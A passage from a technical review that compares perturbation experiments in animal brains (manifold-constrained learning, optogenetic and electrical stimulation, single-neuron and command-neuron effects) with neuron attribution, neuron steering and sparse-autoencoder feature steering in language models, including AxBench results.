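| Original | n₁ + n₂ − n₃ − n₄ | 2a − 2b | Raise a |
| Patterns shuffled | n₃ + n₄ − n₁ − n₂ | 2b − 2a | Raise b |
| Neurons 2 and 3 shuffled | n₁ + n₃ − n₂ − n₄ | 0 | Fire neuron 1 without neuron 2 |

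In the last row, none of the monkey's usual activity moves the cursor. Sadtler and colleagues avoided maps this extreme. They picked shuffles that were hard enough to give the monkey something to learn, but not too hard to use.

The monkeys then had 600 trials (monkey J) or 400 trials (monkey L) with the new map. Sadtler and colleagues scored learning from success rate and speed, where 1 meant a full return to the earlier level and 0 meant no improvement. The monkeys regained good control with maps inside the manifold, but their control stayed impaired with maps outside it. The difference was significant in both monkey J (28 sessions inside, 39 outside, P < 10⁻⁶) and monkey L (14 inside, 15 outside, P < 10⁻³). After practicing a map inside the manifold, the monkeys were briefly worse with the original map when it came back, which is a sign of real learning. They showed no such after-effect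 after practicing a map outside the manifold.

The two kinds of map disrupted performance equally at first, lay at similar angles to the original map, and required similar changes in each unit's preferred movement direction, so these factors are unlikely to explain why maps outside the manifold were harder. In monkey J, however, the shuffles outside the manifold involved 39 units on average, which gave the monkey many more dimensions to search than the ten inside the manifold. For monkey L, Sadtler and colleagues shuffled ten blocks of units instead of individual units, so there were 3,628,800 possible maps of either kind. This makes monkey L's sessions the cleaner evidence, although there are fewer of them.

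### Learning new patterns over days

Oby and colleagues showed in 2019 that monkeys can learn maps outside the manifold, but this took progressive training over several days, as Feulner and Clopath (2021) note in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*.

Feulner and Clopath used simulated networks to look for the reason. They trained the networks on the cursor task, changed the map, and let the networks adjust their connections. To adjust them, a network has to translate an error in the cursor's velocity into an error for each neuron. Given the correct translation, the networks learned both kinds of map equally well, and their connections changed by similar amounts. When Feulner and Clopath added noise to the translation, or withheld it from some neurons, the networks learned maps inside the manifold better than maps outside it.

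The gap was widest when the translation itself had to be learned by comparing the network's activity with the cursor's movement. Six trials gave almost as good an estimate as 50 inside the manifold, but the method failed completely outside it. The four-neuron example suggests why: as long as neurons 1 and 2 fire together, the cursor's movement provides no evidence about which of them caused it. The simulated networks could learn maps outside the manifold only when Feulner and Clopath introduced the change in small steps, much like the monkeys' progressive training.

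Fixed wiring may also contribute. When Feulner and Clopath allowed only some connections to change, the fixed ones tended to hold activity inside the original manifold. But if the main difficulty is finding out which neurons to change, it is a learner's problem that an experimenter who stimulates neurons directly doesn't have to solve. The results of Sadtler and colleagues are therefore strong evidence about what a monkey can learn in an afternoon, but they are not much help in predicting which outside push would work best.

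Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, describe a case where keeping learning within the manifold does help. They confined the activity of a simulated network to a few dimensions and trained a readout to follow a sine wave. FORCE, a standard training algorithm, did poorly because it spread its adjustments over directions in which the activity never varied. A rule that continually estimated the manifold and adjusted the readout only within it succeeded. Both methods worked when the activity could use all its dimensions, so FORCE did poorly because of the confinement.

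### Running activity backward

A monkey may be able to produce every state on its manifold but be unable to produce them in a different order. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, Oby, Degenhart and colleagues (2025) used a brain-computer interface to challenge monkeys to violate the natural time course of activity in motor cortex, including by going through the usual sequence in reverse. Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work, reports that the monkeys saw feedback on how to break the sequence and could earn a reward for doing so, but were unable to change it.

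The linear model of Shenoy and Kao helps explain why reversal would be so hard. Suppose the matrix A turns the latent state 10 degrees clockwise at every time step, around a circle of radius 1. Moving clockwise then requires no input. Moving counterclockwise at the same pace requires an input at every step that shifts the state by 20 degrees, a distance of about 0.35. Over a full circle, the sizes of these inputs add up to 12.5, even though every state along the way is on the manifold. How hard a state is to reach therefore depends on where the activity is now and where it is heading, as well as on whether the state is on the manifold.

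In *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, a commentary on the experiment, Orsborn (2025) describes the limit as one on rapid change. That leaves open whether days of training could loosen the limit, as they did for maps outside the manifold. External interventions may also be able to alter activity more than the monkeys could through their own efforts. Shenoy and Kao mention that cooling brain tissue appears to slow activity along its usual path.

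### A large push that left the reach unchanged

O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, imposed activity on motor and premotor cortex while monkeys reached for targets, to test three accounts of how motor cortex works. If it is a reservoir that can generate patterns in many dimensions, almost any push should set off complex, long-lasting activity. If inputs from elsewhere drive activity along a fixed path, every push should fade quickly. If a small subspace governs how activity develops, pushes into that subspace should have lasting effects, while all others should fade.

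O'Shea and colleagues used 200-millisecond pulses of light to activate excitatory neurons at four sites in two monkeys, and recorded 205 to 246 neurons around each site over many sessions. The light moved the population's state farther than the largest distance between any two states in normal reaching. The push therefore took activity outside its normal range, though not necessarily outside the flat subspace that the normal states span. After the light went off, the displacement disappeared quickly. The reaches did not change, regardless of when the pulse came, except for a modest delay in starting when the light hit premotor cortex at the moment of the go cue.

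More of the push than expected by chance lay in the high-variance subspace that PCA finds from normal reaches. Researchers usually assume that this subspace also governs how activity develops. A linear model that O'Shea and colleagues fitted to normal trials relied in effect on this assumption, and it wrongly predicted that the push would fade slowly. The model predicted the decay correctly only after they included stimulated trials in the fit, and it failed again when they shuffled the push across neurons.

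Their explanation relies on the balance between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Suppose a circuit has one neuron of each type, with activity measured relative to baseline. At each step, both neurons' activity becomes five times the current difference between them (excitatory minus inhibitory). If light raises the excitatory neuron's activity by 1, both neurons are 5 above baseline one step later. The difference is then zero, so both return to baseline at the next step. Many kinds of input can cause this joint surge, so PCA finds a lot of variance in the direction where both neurons rise together. But the surge has no lasting effect on what the circuit does.

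O'Shea and colleagues built this balance into simulated networks of 1,500 to 2,500 units, each with a governing subspace that had one dimension for every hundred units. On average, a random push has only about a tenth of its length (√(1/100)) inside such a subspace. The networks reproduced the rapid decay even though the researchers had fitted them only to trials without stimulation. The size of a push is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and so is its overlap with the directions where activity varies most.

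### Electrical current that moved the hand

Electrical stimulation did visibly push the hand off its path in some sessions, mainly when O'Shea and colleagues stimulated primary motor cortex in the middle of a reach. They delivered trains of current pulses, usually lasting 200 milliseconds, to two other monkeys.

The current displaced the population much as the light had, but in some sessions it also pulled the states for different reaches toward one another. The light had left the differences between these states intact because it added the same displacement to each. O'Shea and colleagues measured the contraction as the variance among states with stimulation divided by the variance without it. A ratio of 0.64, for example, means that distances between states shrank to 80% of normal.

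Across 12 sessions in primary motor cortex (11 with current and one with light), contraction accounted for 63% of the variance in how much stimulation changed the hand's velocity. The length of the push did not predict the change. In premotor cortex, the relationship with contraction was weaker and not statistically significant.

Light and current are hard to compare directly because O'Shea and colleagues used them in different monkeys and the two methods act on tissue differently. Current also excites axons, possibly including those that connect cortex with the thalamus, so it may have moved the hand partly through neurons outside the recorded population. O'Shea and colleagues regard the purely additive effect of their light as a special case and expect that stronger light, or light aimed at particular cell types, could change behavior.

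Better evidence for a governing subspace is the recovery after stimulation. The simulated networks, again fitted only to normal trials, predicted how activity in that subspace would develop during the 200 milliseconds after the current stopped, and in most datasets the predictions correlated strongly with the recordings. Scrambling the networks' dynamics while keeping their typical timescales made the predictions worse. These results argue against the fixed-path account, in which the effects of the current should have faded quickly. They also show that normal recordings can help predict the response to a disturbance if the model has the right structure.

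### Silencing one hemisphere or both

A circuit can also withstand a push because another part of it holds a copy of the information. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied this in mice that judged the position of a pole and, after a delay, licked left or right to report it. During the delay, many neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a premotor region, fire at different rates depending on the upcoming lick, a difference called selectivity.

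When Li and colleagues briefly silenced ALM in one hemisphere with light, the activity that would drive the planned lick returned quickly. When they silenced it in both, selectivity did not recover, so the restored plan must have come from the untouched hemisphere. They also cut the corpus callosum, the fibers that connect the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could maintain its planning activity without the other. Their released data cover 91 recording sessions in 19 mice, and seven of the mice were used in the corpus callosum experiment.

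Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both hemispheres at once. Over 79 sessions in 27 mice, silencing one hemisphere lowered the share of correct choices from 83.9% to 77.3%. Average selectivity at the end of the delay fell from 2.87 to 2.24 spikes per second. The mice kept about four fifths of both their selectivity and their performance above chance (50%).

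These averages combine very different outcomes. Chen and colleagues measured how much selectivity each hemisphere kept while the other was silent, a quantity they call modularity. In some mice, both hemispheres kept most of their selectivity, and these mice recovered best. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also abolished selectivity in the right, and it did not return when the light went off. Strain, sex and age did not explain the variation, but the task influenced it. Mice in the standard task felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere, and whenever one hemisphere depended on the other, the right depended on the left. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the direction of dependence reversed.

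The hemispheres must share information to keep their plans consistent and to restore each other's activity after a disruption, but a hemisphere whose activity always followed the other's would lose its plan when the other fell silent. Chen and colleagues propose that the strength of the interaction depends on the hemispheres' current activity, which would let an intact hemisphere stay unaffected by a disrupted one and then help restore it.

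Silencing in mice and light pulses in monkeys had limited effects on behavior for different reasons. The light mostly missed the subspace that governs reaching, whereas silencing wiped out the relevant activity in one hemisphere and the other hemisphere restored it. This recovery complicates attempts to control behavior by intervening in a single place. Measurements taken only during the silencing would overstate its effect on the lick, and results from one mouse might not apply to another, because the outcome depends on how the untouched hemisphere responds.

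### Comparing pushes of equal strength

None of these experiments compares on-manifold and off-manifold stimulation of equal strength. In the brain-computer interface studies, the experimenters changed the neural activity the monkeys had to produce but stimulated no neurons. When O'Shea and colleagues switched from light to electrical current, they changed much more than the direction of the push. In the mouse experiments, researchers silenced a region without aiming for any particular state.

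Shenoy and Kao (2021) explain that precise on-manifold stimulation is difficult because it generally requires exciting some individual neurons and inhibiting others with millisecond timing. They point to experiments that used light to activate selected groups of cells as steps toward this.

A fair comparison would push the same neurons in the same animal, with the same total change in firing, and vary only the direction. Experimenters would have to record the population during stimulation to check where its state actually went, and keep recording afterward in case another region restored the original activity. They would also need to distinguish directions in which activity varies a lot from directions that govern later activity. Otherwise, an on-manifold push might fail only because it ran along directions that don't affect what the circuit does next.

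## When one or a few cells change behavior

O'Shea and colleagues used light pulses to displace the activity of a whole population of neurons without changing the monkeys' reaches. But a burst of spikes in one cortical neuron can move a rat's whiskers, and activating four neurons can make a fly walk backward.

### One neuron in the whisker system

Michael Brecht's group stimulated single neurons in the system rats use to move their whiskers and feel with them. In *What do single neurons in the rat's brain contribute to movement*, Brecht (2006) reported that spikes in one motor cortex cell of a lightly anesthetized rat set off long sequences of small, slow movements of several whiskers. More spikes shortened the delay before the movement but had little effect on its size. Spike frequency determined the movement's size and direction. Excitatory and inhibitory cells moved the whiskers in opposite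 directions.

In the facial nucleus, where neurons connect directly to the whisker muscles, each spike instead caused a brief twitch after a fixed delay, usually in a single whisker. Control is therefore more predictable close to the muscle but covers less of the behavior.

Ebbesen, Doron and colleagues (2016), in *Vibrissa motor cortex activity suppresses contralateral whisking behavior*, recorded from the same area of motor cortex and found that its activity fell when rats whisked freely or touched objects and other rats. So the motor cortex result does not show that rats normally move their whiskers this way. Changing a cell's activity can affect a movement even if the animal does not use that cell to start it.

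Brecht's group also tested whether awake rats could notice spikes in one neuron of the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They first trained the rats to break an infrared beam with the tongue when a weak current stimulated many cells there. Then they mixed in trials in which they made a single cell fire 5 to 40 spikes. The rats responded in 25.8% of these trials, compared with 19.9% of trials without stimulation. Current too weak to make the cell fire had no effect, and neither did twice the usual current delivered outside the cell, so the spikes caused the extra responses.

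The effect disappeared around trials in which the rats had missed the stronger stimulation of many cells. Lapses in attention may explain this, since arousal and attention can improve detection, as *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* notes in its introduction. Brecht (2009), in *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour*, puts the typical stimulation at about 14 spikes and describes the effect as weak on average but sometimes strong for individual cells. Inhibitory cells had stronger effects than excitatory ones, according to a review by Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*.

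Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008), however, stimulated single neurons in the part of the thalamus that handles whisker signals and found that the rats responded no more often than without stimulation. This surprised them because the region has relatively few neurons, so each might be expected to have a larger effect.

### How many cells a mouse can detect

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, varied the number of stimulated cells. They aimed laser light at chosen excitatory neurons in the barrel cortex of mice while imaging the activity of those neurons and their neighbors. The mice first learned to lick for sugar water when broad illumination activated the whole area. The experimenters then dimmed the light over several days and switched to targeting groups of 200 neurons. Twelve mice licked in 88% of trials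 with 200 targets, compared with 11% of trials without stimulation.

Dalgleish and colleagues then mixed in trials that targeted smaller groups of neurons, down to five. On average, slightly fewer than half of the targeted neurons became active, so they counted active neurons instead of targets. The mice needed about 14 active neurons to detect the stimulation, though this threshold fell with practice. Detection leveled off at about 37 active neurons.

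These are tiny numbers for a brain with many millions of neurons, but it hardly mattered which neurons they were. Dalgleish and colleagues chose cells that made enough of the light-sensitive protein, whatever their normal role, and did not try to find the same ones again the next day. Licking was the only response the mice could give, and training had linked it to extra activity in this area. The result is strong evidence that mice can detect a very small disturbance, but much weaker evidence that 14 cells could steer a mouse toward a behavior it had not learned to connect with them.

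### Command neurons

In some invertebrates, single cells trigger complete behaviors without any training, and researchers can find the same cell in every animal. In *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, Kupfermann and Weiss (1990) restate their earlier definition of a command neuron as a cell whose activity is both necessary and sufficient for a specific behavior. Experimenters test necessity by removing or silencing the cell and checking whether the behavior still occurs, and sufficiency by making the cell fire and checking whether the whole behavior follows.

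Sometimes only a group of cells passes both tests. *The command neuron concept* (1978), which defined the tests, calls such a group a command system. Its members are called command elements if they produce part of the behavior when fired alone, and modulatory elements if they produce nothing alone but change what the other members produce.

The best-known examples are in crayfish. *The giant escape neurons of crayfish* (Herberholz, 2022) describes pairs of giant neurons that run the length of the nervous system and trigger tail-flips away from a threat. Different pairs send the animal in opposite directions. The neurons are fast because they are large, and few synapses separate them from the muscles. *Neural circuitry of a polycystin-mediated hydrodynamic startle response for predator avoidance* explains that crayfish have a second escape circuit, without giant neurons, which allows more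 varied responses to less sudden threats. A giant neuron can therefore be necessary for one kind of escape but not for escaping in general.

Command neurons do well on three of the five tests of reliable control, because their effects are large and consistent and carry over to other animals. They usually do badly on graded response. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* describes the behaviors they trigger as all-or-none, rigid and closely tied to a particular stimulus. It also warns that claiming a neuron is sufficient for a behavior assumes the rest of the circuit is intact.

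### What command-like neurons recruit in flies

A fruit fly has about 1,300 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In experiments, activating two to four of these neurons can produce a complete behavior, although many more are active when the fly performs the same behavior spontaneously. Researchers call the two to four cells "command-like" because they are sufficient for the behavior but have not been shown to be necessary.

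In *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) used light to activate three sets of command-like neurons in flies while they imaged the axons of other descending neurons. The sets were DNp09 (two cells, forward walking), aDN2 (two cells, antennal grooming) and MDN (four cells, backward walking). All three activated other descending neurons, DNp09 the most strongly and MDN the least. DNp09 still activated them after the nerve cord was cut, so connections within the brain are enough to produce the effect. In a wiring diagram of the fly brain, each set makes direct, probably excitatory connections to other descending neurons.

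To test whether the behaviors needed these extra neurons, Braun and colleagues removed the flies' heads. A headless fly can live for hours, and light can still activate the cut axons in its nerve cord, but the signal can no longer spread through the brain to other descending neurons. They repeated the test with nine more sets of neurons, after predicting the results from the wiring diagram.

| Neurons | Behavior in intact flies | Other descending neurons contacted directly | Result in headless flies |
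|---|---|---|---|
| DNp09 | Forward walking | 32 | Lost, only the abdomen contracted |
| aDN2 | Antennal grooming | 23 | Lost, only the front legs moved toward the head |
| DNb02 | Turning | 20 | Lost, only the front legs flexed |
| MDN | Backward walking | 14 | Kept |
| DNg14 | Dipping and vibrating the abdomen | 0 | Kept |

Forward walking, antennal grooming and turning therefore needed the brain network, as did a backward retreat triggered by another set of neurons (DNp42). Backward walking triggered by MDN did not need it, and neither did simple movements such as curling the abdomen, rubbing the forelegs and extending the ovipositor, the egg-laying organ. The giant fiber neurons fit the same pattern, since each contacts only three or four other descending neurons and earlier work had shown that they trigger escape even in headless flies.

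Decapitation is a crude test because it removes sensory input and every other brain cell along with the recruited neurons. Braun and colleagues tried silencing descending neurons with light instead, but this reached only a fraction of them and made the flies groom. The decapitation experiment therefore shows only that forward walking needs something in the brain besides DNp09. The recruited network is the most likely candidate, because the number of connections predicted which behaviors the flies would lose.

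Braun and colleagues suggest that a behavior needs a larger network when the fly has to control more body parts. Backward walking triggered by MDN depends on active movement of only the two hind legs, whereas forward walking triggered by DNp09 needs any two of the three pairs of legs. But even MDN does not produce backward walking by itself. Feng, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed control of motor circuits for backward walking in Drosophila*, describe MDN as changing the dynamics of the circuits that move the legs. The population of neurons that produces backward walking is in the nerve cord, so decapitation leaves it intact.

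### Input level and mechanism level

The input level of an intervention is what the experimenter changes directly, such as one cell. The mechanism level is the activity through which that change affects behavior, and it may involve hundreds of cells. A successful one-cell experiment shows that changing one cell can affect behavior, but not how many cells the mechanism involves.

The difference matters for the earlier example of 10,000 neurons with weights of 0.01, where a single neuron had to move by 100 to change the behavior by 1. That calculation assumed that the other neurons stayed put. If they respond, the effect of raising one neuron by 1 is

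effect = w₁ + Σ aⱼ wⱼ

where w₁ is the stimulated neuron's own weight, aⱼ is the resulting change in neuron j, and wⱼ is the weight of neuron j. Suppose the stimulated neuron raises 200 others by 0.5 each. The total effect is 0.01 + 200 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 1.01, so a push about a hundred times smaller is now enough. If the stimulated neuron also lowers another 200 by 0.5, the effect falls back to 0.01. Cutting its connections has the same result, and this is roughly what decapitation did to DNp09.

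Cortex can both amplify and cancel a change in one or a few cells. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* discusses an experiment on mouse visual cortex in which stimulating one cell activated 20 of 1,152 other excitatory cells and 5 of 17 inhibitory cells of one type. Knauer and Stüttgen stimulated 17 cells, one at a time, in two anesthetized rats. Of 630 nearby units, 50 changed their firing rate, compared with about 32 expected by chance, and more slowed down than sped up. When Dalgleish and colleagues stimulated cells in mice, suppression of neighboring cells grew with the number of activated cells and kept the overall balance near its normal level, but the mice still detected the stimulation.

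Timing can matter as much as the amount of activity. Doron, von Heimendahl and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking Irregularity and Frequency Modulate the Behavioral Report of Single-Neuron Stimulation*, found that rats detected irregular stimulation of one neuron more easily than steady stimulation, and that longer stimulation gave no advantage. Bernardi, Doron and colleagues (2021), in *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, simulated the 2,600 neurons around a stimulated cell to look for an explanation. They could reproduce the rats' behavior, at least for the most common type of excitatory cell, with a detector that subtracted the network's activity a moment earlier from its current activity, but not with one that added up the activity.

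The subtraction explains why duration had so little effect. If a steady current raises the network's activity from 5 to 6, a detector with a delay of 10 milliseconds registers a difference of 1 for 10 milliseconds and then nothing, however long the current lasts. An irregular current keeps changing the activity, so the detector has more chances to respond. In this model, the rat responds to a change in the population's activity, even though the experimenter stimulated only one cell.

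### When one cell is a usable handle

Single cells are most useful for steering behavior where many signals have to pass through few neurons. Descending neurons make up only about 1% of the neurons in a fly's brain, according to *Descending neuron population dynamics during odor-evoked and spontaneous limb-dependent behaviors*, and they are the only route from the brain to the nerve cord. But a bottleneck is not enough, since the whisker region of the thalamus is also small and the rats did not notice when one of its cells fired.

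A single cell is also more useful for steering behavior if other researchers can find it again. Genetic tools let them target DNp09 in one fly after another. The individual cortical neurons in these rat and mouse experiments have no such genetic labels, so finding an unusually effective cell in one rat's barrel cortex does little to help researchers choose a cell in the next rat. Showing that monkeys share population dynamics likewise required matching whole populations.

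Finally, the downstream circuit has to turn the cell's activity into the desired behavior without canceling it. Light activates the same two DNp09 neurons in intact and headless flies, but it produces the desired behavior only in intact ones. Such circuits evolved for escape and walking, and training linked cortical activity to licking in the mice. Without such a circuit, an experimenter has to supply the right pattern across many cells directly.

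## Neurons and sparse features in language models

Researchers can read every neuron in a language model, set any of them to any value, and rerun the same prompt with everything else unchanged, which no brain experiment allows. The hard part is choosing what to change, because even a mid-sized model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Choosing and steering a neuron

Testing each neuron separately would take one run of the model per neuron. Attribution scores estimate all the effects together. Researchers first pick a number m that describes the behavior, such as how much higher the model scores "are" than "is" after "The parents". They then compare a neuron's activation on this input, v, with its activation v′ on a counterfactual input that calls for the other verb ("The parent"):

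attribution = (v − v′) × (slope of m with respect to v)

A single backward pass, the same computation that networks use in training, gives the slopes for every neuron.

The slope at one point can misstate a neuron's effect on m. Suppose m rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If v is 4 and v′ is 0, the slope at 4 is zero, so the score is zero, although lowering the activation to 0 would reduce m by 1. Integrated gradients, a standard remedy, averages the slope over the whole path from v′ to v. The slope is 1 for a quarter of this path and zero for the rest, so the score is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which matches the actual reduction in m.

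Arora and colleagues used ten points along the path, which takes ten backward passes. They also tried RelP, which needs only one because it freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the current input, making the model linear, with the same slope everywhere. RelP found better sets of neurons in almost all their comparisons.

One method steers a chosen neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor α. A factor of 0 silences the neuron, 1 leaves it unchanged, 2 doubles its activation, and a negative factor reverses the sign. Multiplication cannot activate a neuron whose activation is zero. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), which aims to control investment bias with one neuron, avoids this limitation by adding a fixed amount to the neuron's activation at every token.

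### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested attribution on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers", which the model should continue with "like" and not "likes". For each of four sentence types, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of inputs, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs using mean ablation. This method fixes a neuron at its average activation over the dataset, so the neuron no longer carries information about the current sentence.

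Two measures describe the result:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m(model) is the preference for the correct verb in the intact model, and m(nothing) is the preference when every neuron is ablated. m(circuit) is the preference when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and m(rest) is the preference when only the circuit is ablated. Suppose the preference is 5 in the intact model, 1 with every neuron ablated, 4.6 with the circuit alone and 1.4 with the rest alone. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. Despite the name, lower completeness is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because ablating it lowers the preference as far as ablating every neuron does.

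With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures (the same neuron at two token positions counts as two). The down-projection, the matrix that compresses the neurons into the MLP's output, probably explains the earlier finding that circuits made of output coordinates have to be about 100 times larger. An important neuron's contribution is a single number before the down-projection. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of all the neurons, so that contribution is then spread over thousands of coordinates, and a circuit has to include many of them to preserve it.

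### The "Texas" circuit

Ablation shows which neurons a behavior depends on, but steering also has to replace that behavior with a specific other one. Arora and colleagues tested this with 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

For the Dallas question, attribution selected 257 neurons. The researchers narrowed these by hand to 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering every group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's name. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Because the researchers picked neurons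 with clear descriptions and chose a factor for each group, the result is evidence that such groups exist, but it does not estimate how often a neuron's description predicts its effect.

Arora and colleagues tested a single neuron more systematically, varying its factor from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. They used the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, which is in layer 23 and whose description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. On most questions, steering this neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. As with the command-like neurons in flies, changing one neuron can be enough to change the output, but this neuron can redirect the answer only because other neurons have already computed which state the question is about.

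All these tests are short and measure only the next token. Subject-verb agreement is a choice between two verb forms, and the capital questions have one correct answer. An agent may write thousands of tokens, and each steered token becomes part of the input for later ones, so an edit that works for one word could still disrupt a longer text.

### How hard one neuron can push

In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) offers a rule for when a single neuron can control a behavior without ruining the text. A neuron affects later layers by adding a multiple of a fixed direction to the residual stream. Liu measures this push in units of a budget, B, the length of the residual stream divided by the length of that direction, so a push of one budget adds a contribution as long as the residual stream itself.

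In this account, the effect of steering depends on the cosine between the steered residual stream and the neuron's direction. If the two start at right angles, a push of x budgets raises the cosine to x/√(1 + x²), which is 0.71 for one budget and 0.89 for two. If a behavior switches at a cosine of 0.6 and the text becomes incoherent at 0.8, pushes between 0.75 and 1.33 budgets work. If the behavior switches only at 0.9, no push works, because the text becomes incoherent first. Liu applies the rule to switching language, choosing an arithmetic operator, and refusal, each with its own switching point.

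Spreading an intervention over a few dozen units avoids having to change any one of them as much. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) does this with coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, which the paper calls neurons although they are not MLP neurons. It tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, with no examples in the prompt. Changing 64 coordinates raised average accuracy from at most 0.28 to between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model and type of task. A common kind of steering vector reached 0.33 to 0.63 at its best layer in the two models that allowed the comparison.

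Choosing the coordinates by attribution alone gave much worse results (0.53 to 0.74). Even among the 16 coordinates with the highest predicted effect on English-French translation, some lowered the score of the correct word, and the best strength for each depended on the others. Ernst and colleagues therefore repeatedly re-estimated the effects and adjusted each strength separately. They scored only the next token, as Arora and colleagues did in their tests.

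### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that describes a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It is a response to superposition, which suggests that the right units for steering may be directions that no single neuron matches. For an activation x, an SAE computes

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The list z has one entry per feature and is much longer than x. The function σ sets entries below a threshold to zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training minimizes

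‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second counts the features in use, and λ determines how much each one costs.

The earlier example with three colors in two neurons shows why reconstruction is imperfect. An SAE whose encoder and decoder both use the red, green and blue directions reconstructs pure red exactly, because it sets the negative readings for green and blue to zero. But when red and green are both fully active, each halves the other's reading because their directions overlap, so the reconstruction is half as long as the original. Training can reduce such errors but usually can't eliminate them.

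To steer with feature f, researchers often clamp its entry in z to a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this and then add back the reconstruction error, x − x̂, so that nothing else in the activation changes. Since the decoder is linear, the result simplifies to

x′ = x + (α − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction. If the feature is at 30 and the clamp is 200, the edit adds 170 times d_f. Steering with an SAE feature is therefore steering along a direction. What the SAE contributes is a list of candidate directions that researchers can find without labeled examples of any concept.

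Researchers who steer with sparse features need to know what each feature stands for. They usually give a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask it for a label. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts many of these labels.

### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with other ways of making a model include a concept in its answers. They tested two layers each in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer drawn from Neuronpedia's labels. Methods that need training data received 144 examples per concept. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on relevance to the instruction, and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the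 steering strength using five instructions and measured the score on five others.

| Method | Mean score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Finetuning a few added parameters (LoReFT) | 0.741 |
| Finetuning all parameters (2B model only) | 0.676 |
| Finetuning a few added parameters (LoRA) | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and produce the concept (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
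| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 |

The difference in means, the simplest kind of steering vector, worked better than SAE features but much worse than prompting. With every method the researchers used, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction.

The two SAE rows again show that a feature that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer it well. Features with the matching label detected their concepts with a score of 0.695, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing features by how well they detected the concept in the training examples raised this score to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor SAE results are partly due to the labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. If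 a label is wrong, the feature gets a lower score for failing to produce a concept it never represented.

### Did Wu and colleagues choose the wrong features?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the problem was the choice of features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. To find output features, they first multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final state into scores for words, and list the 20 words that score highest. They then amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check how likely and how highly ranked the best of these words becomes. The output score is

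S_out = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the word's rank, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p is the word's probability. Arad and colleagues subtract the same quantity without steering, which is close to zero for a neutral prompt.

In Gemma-2-2B, a feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Amplifying it had little effect until the model started repeating "school". Amplifying a feature in layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few features had both high input and high output scores. Input features were mostly in the first half of the network, and output features were mostly in the last third.

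Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, with and without features that had low output scores.

| Layer | SAE score from Wu and colleagues | Rerun, all features | Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

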